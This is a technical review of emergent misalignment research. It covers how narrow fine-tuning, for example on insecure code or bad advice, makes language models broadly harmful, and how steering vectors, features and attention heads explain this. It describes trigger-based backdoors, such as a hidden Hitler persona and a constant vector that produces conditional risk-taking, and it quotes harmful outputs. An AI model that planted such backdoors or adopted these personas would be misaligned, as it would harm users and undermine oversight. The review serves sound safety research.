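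Schreiber and Goldstein tested how general the original result is, using secure code as the control throughout. They replicated it in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became broadly misaligned in both of two training runs. Three others did so in one run. Given the test prompt "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", DeepSeek trained on secure code answered "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun. Larger models showed a bigger effect (r = 0.67), and the two open models that showed it in both runs had over 200 billion parameters. Training on reckless medical advice produced significant misalignment in all 12 models they tried, though the test questions about harm and safety were closer to this training data than to insecure code.

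The change can also depend on context, as models seem to learn from the training data when to give harmful answers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, under 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 25% when an instruction made the format resemble the coding tasks. In another dataset, only the fish recipes were poisonous, and the resulting misalignment appeared only in questions with a fishing or maritime theme.

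### Bird names and biographical answers

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025) moved away from harmful data. It reported the bird-name experiment, in which the fine-tuned model acted as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

Other datasets can have similar effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers that change a model's behaviour elsewhere. One behaviour they describe is acting as if it were the nineteenth century, which they test with questions such as what year it is. The search produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours. They tuned the datasets on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but many had the same effect in other model families and sizes.

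A second experiment in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* used 90 harmless answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The training data also contained 3,000 ordinary examples, and a formatting feature set the 90 apart. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on this dataset, it still called itself ChatGPT in ordinary use. With the formatting feature in the prompt, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the standard misalignment questions were harmful. Each of the 90 answers would fit many other people, so the model must have combined several to identify Hitler, as with the distances to Paris.

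In another experiment, the training examples included an instruction that gave the model a different reason for the odd answers. This suppressed the identity in nine of ten models when they were tested without the instruction, but the identity returned almost every time the instruction was included. The educational code had a similar but weaker effect in GPT-4.1. The model still learns the character, but an innocent explanation seems to tie it to a particular context.

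### Sports teams and politics

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* tested whether training Qwen2.5-32B to favour a region's sports teams would also shift it towards that region's politics. One copy was trained to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, each on just under 100 examples. The Southern model was expected to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. Both then answered nine questions, fixed in advance, by rating from 0 to 9 their support for abortion, immigration and the two main parties, among other things.

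The prediction failed. Both models' answers differed from the original model's, sometimes by several points, but they usually resembled each other and had no clear political direction. For example, both sets of answers supported the right to bear arms more than the original's did, and they also supported abortion. The original model had put at least 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, while the fine-tuned models spread theirs more widely.

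Some of this behaviour looks like damage from fine-tuning. The Southern model occasionally rated its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, and one of its explanations for that score was "Marriage equality is a basic human right". The coastal model was even less coherent. The study also suggests that the models may just have learned to express opinions, since the original model usually denied having any. Training a third model on teams from all over the country would have helped to distinguish these explanations from an effect of region.

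An experiment with one model, a small dataset and one training setup can't rule out this kind of generalisation. But the result is a useful warning about the other experiments, because the Southern model's support for gun rights would have looked like striking confirmation of it if no other model had been tested.

### Did the models already have the concept?

The usual explanation for the successful experiments is that fine-tuning moves a model towards a concept it already has, such as Paris, adding 14 or a malicious programmer. One concept can account for many training examples, and it brings along whatever else the model associates with it. This would explain why a model trained only on distances can choose the right food. Nadaf offers more direct evidence, having found directions for a reckless persona in a model before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during training prevented misalignment,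 but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain most of these results, since the pre-training data cannot have contained "City 50337 is Paris" or a definition of "rkadzu". Recall could still help with part of the task. For example, a model may know many distances from Paris and recognise the pattern, but it would then be using an existing concept. Similarly, memorised code would not explain why a model advocates human eradication.

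Superficial similarity to the training data is a more serious rival explanation for emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues measured how close 822 user prompts were to the training prompts in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Presenting the same training content as code instead of advice or conversation cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) likewise found that misalignment spreads more readily to the same kind of task on a new subject than to a different task on a similar subject.

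The −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best. They also argue that fine-tuning differs from adopting an evil persona, because models instructed to be evil showed no such pattern on average. But the four models they compared differed widely. In Olmo, distance predicted harmfulness about as well under the evil instruction (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65).

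Similarity also can't explain why the answers become harmful. The secure-code control used the same requests as the insecure code, so the test questions were equally similar to the training requests in both cases, yet only the insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning predict how aligned its answers will be afterwards. This fits both explanations, since activations can reflect meaning as well as wording. Most likely, the training answers suggest a character, and similarity to the training prompts affects which questions bring it out.

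*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, which gives this some support. Erosion may well partly explain the results with insecure code. It does not explain why a model would claim to live in the nineteenth century, because removing safety training should not change the date it gives.

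Errors by the language models that score the answers are a smaller problem. For the functions and cities, researchers could compare answers with known facts. For misalignment, *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of two newer judges and found Cohen's kappas of 0.90 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), which put the harmful examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, the judge caught 85% of the answers that people had labelled misaligned and wrongly flagged about 1% of the others, so it would miss misalignment more often than report it falsely. Scores for the degree of harm are less reliable, and those of Li and colleagues correlated with human ratings at only about 0.6.

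Loss of ability could also look like misalignment, as the sports experiment shows. Domingues and colleagues addressed this with eight models and 13 harmful datasets, 12 of which had a control with the same prompts and good answers. They excluded incoherent answers and test questions on the same subject as the training data. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so neither fine-tuning in general nor the test questions can be the cause. Domingues and colleagues also found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which harmful behaviours they showed. So if fine-tuning moves models towards an existing concept, that concept is not always the same.

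Timing is another difficulty for the idea that a model learns to write insecure code by becoming malicious, because the two changes should then appear together. In the runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average before the misalignment became detectable. With medical advice, it appeared after about 39% of the task. The malicious character may build up from the start but take longer to show in answers to unrelated questions, or it may be a by-product of training after the model has mostly learned the task.

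The existing-concept explanation is also much more useful for interpreting results afterwards than for predicting them. Ye and colleagues showed machine learning researchers examples from 64 of their datasets and asked which behaviour each would induce. The researchers were right 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. These datasets came from a search for effects that are hard to foresee, so people might do better with ordinary training data. A frontier language model got 86% on the same test, so the examples contained usable clues to what the models would learn.

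## Steering experiments: replacing fine-tuning with one added vector

If fine-tuning mostly moves a model towards a concept it already has, a much simpler change might have the same effect. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Wang and colleagues tried this in several of the experiments on unstated rules and traits, and found that one such vector could often replace fine-tuning.

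The experiments used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and four tasks. In one, the model was trained to always pick the risky option or always pick the safe one, then asked about its attitude to risk. Two others were the function and city tasks from *Connecting the Dots*. In the fourth, the model learned to take risks only when a trigger phrase appeared in the system prompt, and was then tested on whether it would report this hidden condition, or backdoor.

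### One layer against all layers

Wang and colleagues attached rank-64 LoRA adapters to Gemma's MLPs and froze attention. One version adapted all three MLP matrices in every layer. The other adapted only the last MLP matrix of a single layer, and they repeated it at different depths to see which layer worked best.

On the risk task, one layer worked as well as all of them if it was between about layer 20 and layer 30, and layer 22 worked best. The function 3x + 2 was easiest to learn in layer 2, though a range of early and middle layers worked. For Tokyo, layer 15 was best, and only the layers right next to it also had much effect. So even in one model, with one kind of matrix, the best layer for out-of-context generalisation depends on the task.

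On functions and cities, the adapters in all layers almost completely failed the test, while the single-layer adapters passed it fairly often. Wang and colleagues suggest in a footnote that training one layer avoids overfitting. This is plausible because the all-layer version adapts three matrices in each of more than 40 layers, which gives it well over a hundred times as many trainable parameters. That is enough to fit the training distances separately without linking the codename to Tokyo. A single adapter can only affect the output through the frozen later layers, and the easiest way to improve thousands of predictions at once may be to make the codename act like the name of a city those layers already handle.

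But less restricted training can succeed here, since fine-tuned GPT-3.5 identified the hidden cities. Rank-1 adapters in every layer would be a useful further test, because they would separate the effect of the number of trainable weights from the effect of spreading them across the network.

### Is the adapter adding one vector?

At each token, the adapter's contribution is the difference between the MLP's output with the adapter and without it. Wang and colleagues collected this difference at the last 20 tokens of a training example about lotteries and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about naval history, avoiding the first few tokens of each because the adapter's output sometimes spiked there. That gave 40 vectors and 780 pairs. A rank-64 adapter can write in 64 independent directions, but the cosine similarity of nearly every pair had an absolute value close to 1, which means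 the adapter was writing along almost the same line in both texts.

However, the absolute value of cosine similarity doesn't reflect the vectors' lengths or whether they point in the same or opposite directions. Based on this result alone, the adapter could still add a large vector at a codename and almost nothing elsewhere, which would be a conditional change rather than a constant one.

To better test whether the adapter acts as a constant vector, the researchers extracted the common direction either by taking the first principal component of 20 of the difference vectors (the direction along which they vary most) or by scaling each vector to length 1 and averaging them. They set the length of the result to the adapter's average output along that direction, then added this fixed "natural steering vector" to the base model. On 3x + 2, natural vectors roughly matched the adapter in early layers,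 but their results varied more and they generalised less well. A fixed vector therefore reproduces much of what the adapter does, though some of the adapter's effect probably depends on how its output varies between tokens.

Finally, they trained a single vector instead of an adapter. They froze all of Gemma, started from a random unit vector of a few thousand numbers, and adjusted only that vector by gradient descent to make the training answers more likely. On every task except the backdoor, the trained vector did at least as well on the test as the adapters.

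The researchers had to choose where to add the vector. For risk, they added it only at the last token before the answer, and for functions and cities, only at the codename. Targeting the codename gives the vector some help, because an adapter must learn for itself to act on "City 50337" but not on "Madrid". For these two tasks, "a constant vector" therefore means one vector that the researchers added only at the right word.

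They also added it to the MLP's output, before the normalisation step that precedes the residual stream. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026), a mathematical comparison of steering and fine-tuning, argues that adjustments after a whole layer can express changes that adjustments after the MLP cannot. So if a vector had failed at this position, it might still have worked at another.

### Reading a vector as words

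The logit lens is a quick way to guess what a vector means. It applies the model's unembedding matrix to a vector from the middle of the network, as if that vector were the final activation. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the vector would promote if nothing between that layer and the output changed it.

Wang and colleagues applied this to the natural vector from layer 22 of the model trained to choose safely. The top ten tokens included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and "reductions", along with words for reducing in Chinese, Kannada, Japanese and Russian. The tenth token, "clarinet", was unrelated. The training answers never labelled an option as cautious, so this is fairly good evidence that the adapter had learned the general idea of caution. When the researchers checked layers 20 to 29 by hand, many had readable vectors, and the share of relevant words fell at roughly the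 same layers as the vectors' effect on behaviour. Vectors trained from scratch were harder to read but still produced some relevant words.

The natural vector for Tokyo produced "teger", "URI", "engender" and fragments in several scripts. Its top score was 0.072, only slightly below the safety vector's 0.08, so the scores do not distinguish meaningful lists from meaningless ones. The safety list is convincing only because its words are related in meaning. The function vectors could not be interpreted either.

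This is weaker evidence against a Tokyo concept than it looks, because the logit lens often fails on vectors that work. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested vectors for 12 tasks, such as forming the past tense, in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some vectors that produced the right answer over 90% of the time still gave incoherent lists of tokens. The logit lens can also fail at earlier layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives an example where it produces nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The risk vector came from layer 22 of Gemma, but the Tokyo vector came from layer 15 and the one for 3x + 2 from layer 2.

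Some vectors that are unreadable under the logit lens become readable after multiplication by the matrices that certain attention heads use to copy information. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) studied vectors that make a model refuse requests or stop refusing them. For one of its Gemma 2 2B vectors, the logit lens gave junk before this multiplication and words such as "prohibition", "forbidding" and "never" after it. Nobody seems to have tried this on the Tokyo vector, though it would be easy.

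### Does training find a concept that was already there?

Wang and colleagues propose a "fuzzy hypothesis", which restates the existing-concept explanation in terms of activations. They suggest that the base model's circuits already use a representation of the concept for many purposes, and that both LoRA and direct training of a vector find this representation and push the activations towards it.

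The best evidence for this is that the vector works in a frozen model. Training on distances changed only the vector added at the codename, so when the model answers questions about the city, both its knowledge of Tokyo and the computation that retrieves it must come from weights that training did not change.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, found something very similar with invented words. They added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and trained only its embedding, the vector that represents the word at the network's input. The training prompts asked for "a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, and the example replies all had some property, such as being wrong or flattering. Across seven properties, using the new word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal replies and the examples. Gemma could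 also describe a new word's meaning, although the training included no definitions. Replacing the word with Gemma's description closed 83% of the gap, so the descriptions were mostly accurate. Like the vector added at a codename, a trained embedding changes the model at one word, and the existing weights produce the resulting behaviour.

Some of the associations it used were strange. When asked for synonyms of a word that produced one-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack". Asking the ordinary model for "a lack answer" then shortened its replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. A model may already have concepts that people would not recognise, which is another reason not to expect every vector to be readable.

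The claim that training finds *the* representation is harder to defend. If "City 12345" stands for London, an obvious candidate for the vector is the average of the activations at "London" over many sentences, minus the activations at "City 12345". Wang and colleagues built these naive vectors, which worked on the test in early layers. But the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with them. In the function task, a trained vector was no closer to the naive vector for its own function than to those for other functions. Five training runs on the same function, differing only in the random seed, also gave vectors with low similarity to each other.

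Some mismatch with the naive vector is unsurprising, since subtracting one word's activations from another's also captures differences in spelling and grammar unrelated to location. This doesn't explain the mismatch between vectors trained with different random seeds. In preliminary experiments on the risk task, the same team found more agreement: a trained safety vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with one they extracted from an adapter.

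Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general reason why seeds might disagree. For small changes, adding a vector v with strength α shifts the model's output scores by about αJv, where the matrix J records how sensitive each score is to each activation. If some other vector u has no effect on the output, so that Ju = 0, then

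J(v + u) = Jv

and v + u steers exactly as well as v. Training rewards only the output, so it has no reason to prefer one of these vectors to another, and a run can end up at any of them.

Their experiments give weaker support than the algebra does. They added random vectors of length 1 to steering vectors for traits such as politeness and saw little change, but vectors that short may be negligible compared with the originals. They also found pairs of vectors with similar effects and cosine similarities as low as −0.54, but two vectors that hardly affected the trait would also have similar effects. Nadaf cites a more striking result by Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found over 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all induced the same behaviour.

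Different vectors may still act through the same connections in the model. Cheng and colleagues made refusal vectors by three methods, and the vectors' cosine similarities with each other were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, about a tenth of the connections between attention heads, MLPs and the output were enough to carry at least 85% of its effect. The sets of connections for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a set found for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others. If the same holds for codenames, the existing concept is better thought of as a shared set of downstream connections that many different vectors can activate than as one direction that every training run produces. That version of the hypothesis fits all of Wang and colleagues' results, but they did not test it.

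### How a constant vector can have a conditional effect

With one fixed vector added, Gemma got nearly 100% of new examples of the backdoor task right. The task required it to choose the risky option when the trigger was in the system prompt and the safe option otherwise. The result is surprising because Wang and colleagues added the same vector at the last token in both cases.

Attention offers a way for this to happen. A head scores an earlier position j by the product q·k_j, where q is the current token's query and k_j is that position's key. Adding v to the residual stream adds W_Q v to the query, where W_Q is the head's query matrix. Ignoring normalisation, the new score for position j is

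(q + W_Q v)·k_j = q·k_j + (W_Q v)·k_j

The extra term depends on what is at position j. Suppose it is large for the trigger's tokens and close to zero for all others. If it raises the trigger's score by 5, and the head previously gave the trigger 1% of its attention, the trigger now gets about 60%. The head then copies information from the trigger to the last token, and if that information favours risk, the model gambles. In a prompt without the trigger, the extra term is close to zero at every position, so the head behaves much as it did before.

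Wang and colleagues checked part of this with activation patching. They ran the steered model but replaced the last token's query vectors with those from the unsteered model. Doing this in all layers stopped the trigger from working, so the backdoor depends on the altered queries. The experiment does not show that the heads were reading from the trigger, or that what they copied pointed towards risk, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

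Steering usually depends little on changes in attention scores. When Cheng and colleagues froze all attention scores at their unsteered values, refusal vectors lost only about 9% of their effect on average. Freezing what the heads copied, while letting the scores change, removed 64% of the effect. Making a model always refuse does not require changing where it attends, whereas a backdoor requires the model to detect whether a trigger is present.

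The backdoor result measures behaviour on the training task. The out-of-context test was whether the model would report that it had a backdoor, and both the adapters and the vectors scored below the original model on it. GPT-4o had shown some of this ability, so Gemma may be too small. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites this test as showing that the effects of a constant vector degrade when a trigger hides the behaviour. The effects did degrade, but LoRA failed too, so the vector isn't obviously the cause. The test would have counted against the hypothesis only if LoRA had produced the self-report and a vector had not, but neither generalised on this task.

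### Self-description from a rank-1 adapter

Bozoukov and colleagues simplified this further, using the three kinds of self-description from *Tell me about yourself*: attitude to risk, the security of the model's code, and the secret word in a game. They replaced rank-32 adapters throughout the network with one rank-1 adapter on the last MLP matrix of a single layer. Then they replaced that adapter with a vector, either the first principal component of the adapter's output or one trained from scratch. The table gives the share of answers that fitted what the model had learned to do.

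| Change to the model | Risk | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank-32 adapters, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter, best single layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained from scratch | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

One rank-1 adapter was enough for risk and insecure code but fell somewhat short on the secret words, most clearly on "spring". The single-layer scores are slightly inflated because they come from the best-performing layer for each task (19 for risk, 6 for code and 16 for the secret-word game, each in a different model).

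Extracting a vector is a weaker test here than it was for Wang and colleagues. Their rank-64 adapter could have written in many directions but wrote mostly in one. A rank-1 adapter can only write along one line, so it must have a dominant direction. The third row shows that the size of the adapter's output can be fixed without losing much. The drop from 0.85 to 0.76 on code suggests that varying the size from token to token helped a little on that task.

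Bozoukov and colleagues then asked whether the model had one general representation of its own behaviour. They trained risk and insecure-code versions of the same Qwen model and compared the vectors, finding cosine similarities from −0.27 to 0.19. Projecting the code directions out of the risk vectors left the risk scores at 0.92 or higher, and risk vectors produced the correct self-description of insecure code only about 20% of the time. They conclude that self-awareness in these models is domain-specific.

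The failed transfer is the strongest of this evidence. Low similarity between domains is weak evidence because, in the function task, two runs on the *same* function also gave dissimilar vectors. Removing a direction from a vector that barely points along it can do little damage, since even at a similarity of −0.27 the vector keeps 96% of its length. The individual similarities are also a bit puzzling. The first principal component of a rank-1 adapter's output should lie along the adapter's own B column, so swapping one for the other should change at most the sign of a cosine similarity. Yet the four comparisons that involve only these vectors have absolute values of 0.00, 0.02, 0.12 and 0.27.

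If there is no dedicated mechanism for self-description, one would expect separate vectors. A vector for risk would make a model choose gambles and also say "risky" when asked about its preferences. Preliminary experiments by Wang and colleagues are consistent with this. Rewording the questions to remove "you" made little difference to the steered model's answers, and a risk vector worked at about the same layers for self-descriptions as for choices. They used only ten questions of each type, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

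### From a sufficient vector to an ordinary fine-tune

Some papers now state the result as a general fact about fine-tuning. For example, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* says that "LoRA fine-tuning acts as a constant steering vector". The experiments support a narrower claim, that adding one vector to the base model's activations, without changing its weights, is enough to make it describe itself as risk-loving or treat a codename as Tokyo. Ordinary fine-tuning could produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism.

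A vector can produce the right answer without reproducing the computation that normally leads to it. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, with the answers shuffled to make the examples useless. Adding a steering vector for the task restored much of the correct behaviour. In place of the vector, they also tried inserting the activation that the model produces at the same layer when the examples are correct. But this had less than 2% of the effect of doing the same at all the remaining layers. The steering vectors were 26 times as long as the natural change in activations for a Llama model, and 77 times as long for a Qwen model. When they were scaled down to the natural size, they had almost no effect. These vectors overpowered the model's normal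 processing rather than recreating one of its states.

This worry applies mainly to vectors that researchers train from scratch. Wang and colleagues' natural vectors take both their direction and their length from the adapter, so they are reasonable evidence of how that adapter works. But the adapter is an unusual kind of fine-tune, because it changes only one layer and leaves attention frozen. On the function and city tasks, the all-layer version did not generalise, so the adapter could not be compared with a less restricted fine-tune that succeeded. The all-layer version did generalise on the risk task, and the obvious next experiment is to remove the shared direction from that model and see whether its self-description disappears.

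Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, came closest to this. They studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, 20 of which they had trained themselves to believe false facts. The other 13 came from other researchers and included six with emergent misalignment. For each model, they averaged the difference between its activations and the base model's over the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. Adding more of this average difference to the fine-tuned model made it respond to ordinary requests with text like its training data, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed more than how the model handles the training subject. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice started recommending high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

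They also tested whether the models relied on this constant shift. In three small models with implanted facts, they reset the activations along the shift's direction to their base values. All three models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary web text. So the models did rely on the shift, but it was also a form of overfitting, because they applied it to unrelated text too. The test measured only how well the models predicted documents, not whether they still acted on the implanted facts.

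The constant shift also seems to depend on narrow training data. When the researchers mixed ordinary web text into the training set, most of the shift disappeared. One of the three models then learned the false facts noticeably less well, but the other two still largely learned them. Slocum and colleagues had mixed in as much web text as synthetic documents, and their models still acted on the false claims. A shift that applies to all text therefore can't fully explain beliefs like these, though a vector that appears only when the relevant subject comes up still could. Minder and colleagues also found little or no constant shift in models with broad chat training, which is much closer to how companies fine-tune the assistants people use.

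## Comparisons of activations: directions, features and heads shared by misaligned models

Minder and colleagues measured how fine-tuning shifts a model's activations on unrelated web text. Most research on emergent misalignment instead compares activations on questions that bring out harmful answers. Some studies run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same questions. Others compare the fine-tuned model's activations on its harmful and harmless answers, since even a badly misaligned model gives both. These comparisons may produce a direction in the residual stream, a list of features or a ranking of attention heads. If models trained on different harmful data share one of these, they have probably learned something similar, but a further experiment is needed to find out whether what they share causes the harmful answers.

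### A direction that several models share

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad advice and averaged its residual stream separately over misaligned and aligned answers. Subtracting one average from the other gives a misalignment direction at each layer:

v = mean over misaligned answers − mean over aligned answers

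Adding v to the original model's activations made it misaligned. The researchers also removed v from misaligned models, an operation called ablation. With v scaled to length 1, ablation replaces each activation h with

h − (h·v)v

which keeps everything in h except its component along v. A direction taken from one fine-tune reduced misalignment in others, including models trained on different datasets.

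The directions from models trained on different datasets were also very similar. Their cosine similarities were mostly above 0.8, as Li and colleagues report.

The similarity of the directions is correlational and could come from any feature that harmful answers have in common, such as a blunt tone, whether or not that feature helps to produce them. Steering shows that adding v is enough to cause misalignment, but researchers often add much more of a vector than fine-tuning does. Ablation tests whether a misaligned model relies on the direction at its natural strength. A successful ablation doesn't show what the direction represents, because removing anything that harmful answers need would lower the misalignment rate.

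### Datasets that give different directions

The three datasets behind the 0.8 figure are similar, since in each one people ask for advice (about medicine, money or extreme sports) and get bad answers. Li and colleagues made the same comparison with more varied data, including the insecure code, a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences, and versions of the medical and aesthetic data rewritten as code.

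| Model | Training sets compared | Mean cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

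Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave 4.48% misaligned answers. Ablating its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from Olmo trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. This is one model with little initial misalignment, and a random direction would have been a useful comparison. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a single direction shared by all misaligned models.

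The misalignment direction also does not reliably predict how small changes to a prompt affect harmfulness. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, harmfulness scores varied by 51 to 74 points out of 100 on average. Across three models, the correlation between these scores and the activations' projection onto the misalignment direction ranged from −0.06 to 0.69. A direction fitted to predict harmfulness from the base model's activations gave higher correlations, from 0.53 to 0.75.

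Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained models on data with nothing wrong with it. One dataset had 1,000 questions and answers about selecting animals by sex, which is normal in farming. When four small models trained on it were asked about the treatment of men and women, their share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%. Two other datasets produced similar mistakes about privacy and physical safety. The misalignment stayed narrow, and no model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions more than 2% of the time.

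The researchers used Soligo and colleagues' method to extract a direction for each domain. The three directions were nearly orthogonal. The researchers contrast this with the earlier similarity of 0.8 and take it as strong evidence that their datasets do not teach a single "evilness" vector. That seems right, but it doesn't contradict the earlier result, because these models never became broadly misaligned and sexist advice has little in common with careless handling of data. Similarity between directions seems to depend on how alike the training data and the resulting misbehaviour are, and the earlier study's advice datasets are unusually alike.

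### Features whose activity changes

The difference between the average activations for two sets of answers combines everything that distinguishes the sets. Sparse autoencoders can partly separate these differences by expressing an activation as a sum of many learned directions, called features or latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

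Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activity rose most. They then steered the original model with each feature and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Subtracting these features from misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

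Feature 10, which the team named the "toxic persona", was the most effective of the ten. In pre-training text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, and steering with it makes GPT-4o sound like a comic villain. The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the study. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

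In the OpenAI team's version of the existing-concept explanation, models learn many personas in pre-training, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens those that make such advice more likely. References to a "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some models that the team had rewarded for bad answers.

But the features had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations without increasing factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did increase them. No fine-tuned model's misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by any single feature, so a combination of features is probably responsible, and the team says its understanding of the link between features and behaviour is limited.

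The toxic persona feature can also become more active without broad misalignment. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the misalignment score stayed at zero until the share was between 25% and 75%. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive. The team sees these increases as a possible early warning. Extra activity in this feature is therefore not enough by itself to produce broad misalignment, at least when the increase is small.

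In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the feature analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers in the same domain, so that changes due to the subject matter would cancel out. Between 7% and 27% of features changed in average activity, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total change. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features, even 7% is more than 9,000 features, so a change in activity is weak evidence that a feature matters.

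The researchers read descriptions of the features that had changed most and chose about 30 per model to test. Of these, 20% caused misalignment when used for steering. How much a feature had changed did not predict how well it steered, but choosing features by their descriptions helped, since features picked at random from the same lists almost never caused coherent misalignment. Steering with the strongest feature, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning.

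A feature can cause misalignment without being necessary for it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the features that caused the most misalignment did not reduce it across the different fine-tunes. Other features were effective at reducing misalignment. For example, strengthening a Llama feature for claims about the assistant's role, which harmful fine-tuning had weakened, cut misaligned answers in the medical model from 22.9% to 1.7%.

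Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated 23 of the harmful features. They found many stories about villains and domination, as well as sarcastic writing on a wide range of subjects. Fine-tuning on a feature's top documents made that feature more active for 21 of the 23. But when they trained models on cleaned-up documents for three of the features, the most misaligned model had a misalignment rate of 4.6%, and 32% of its answers were incoherent.

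Model-written questions and answers based on the same documents worked better, reaching 10.4% misalignment with fewer than 10% incoherent answers. The same method produced less misalignment when the source documents were random. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may tie an existing persona to the assistant's role, which a plain web document does not do. That would explain why training can make a feature more active without making the assistant harmful, though the incoherence makes the comparison harder to interpret.

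### Attention heads that recur

Directions and features describe the contents of the residual stream, which attention heads and other components write. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the heads involved. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. For each model, they computed a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. They traced the direction at layer 23 of 36, where fine-tuning had clearly moved activations towards it in all three models.

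They then copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the base model, and measured how far this turned the base model's layer-23 activation at the last prompt token towards the direction. They tested all 368 heads in the earlier layers. Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, ranked in the top five for all three models. If the rankings were random and independent, the expected number of heads in all three top fives would be about 0.001.

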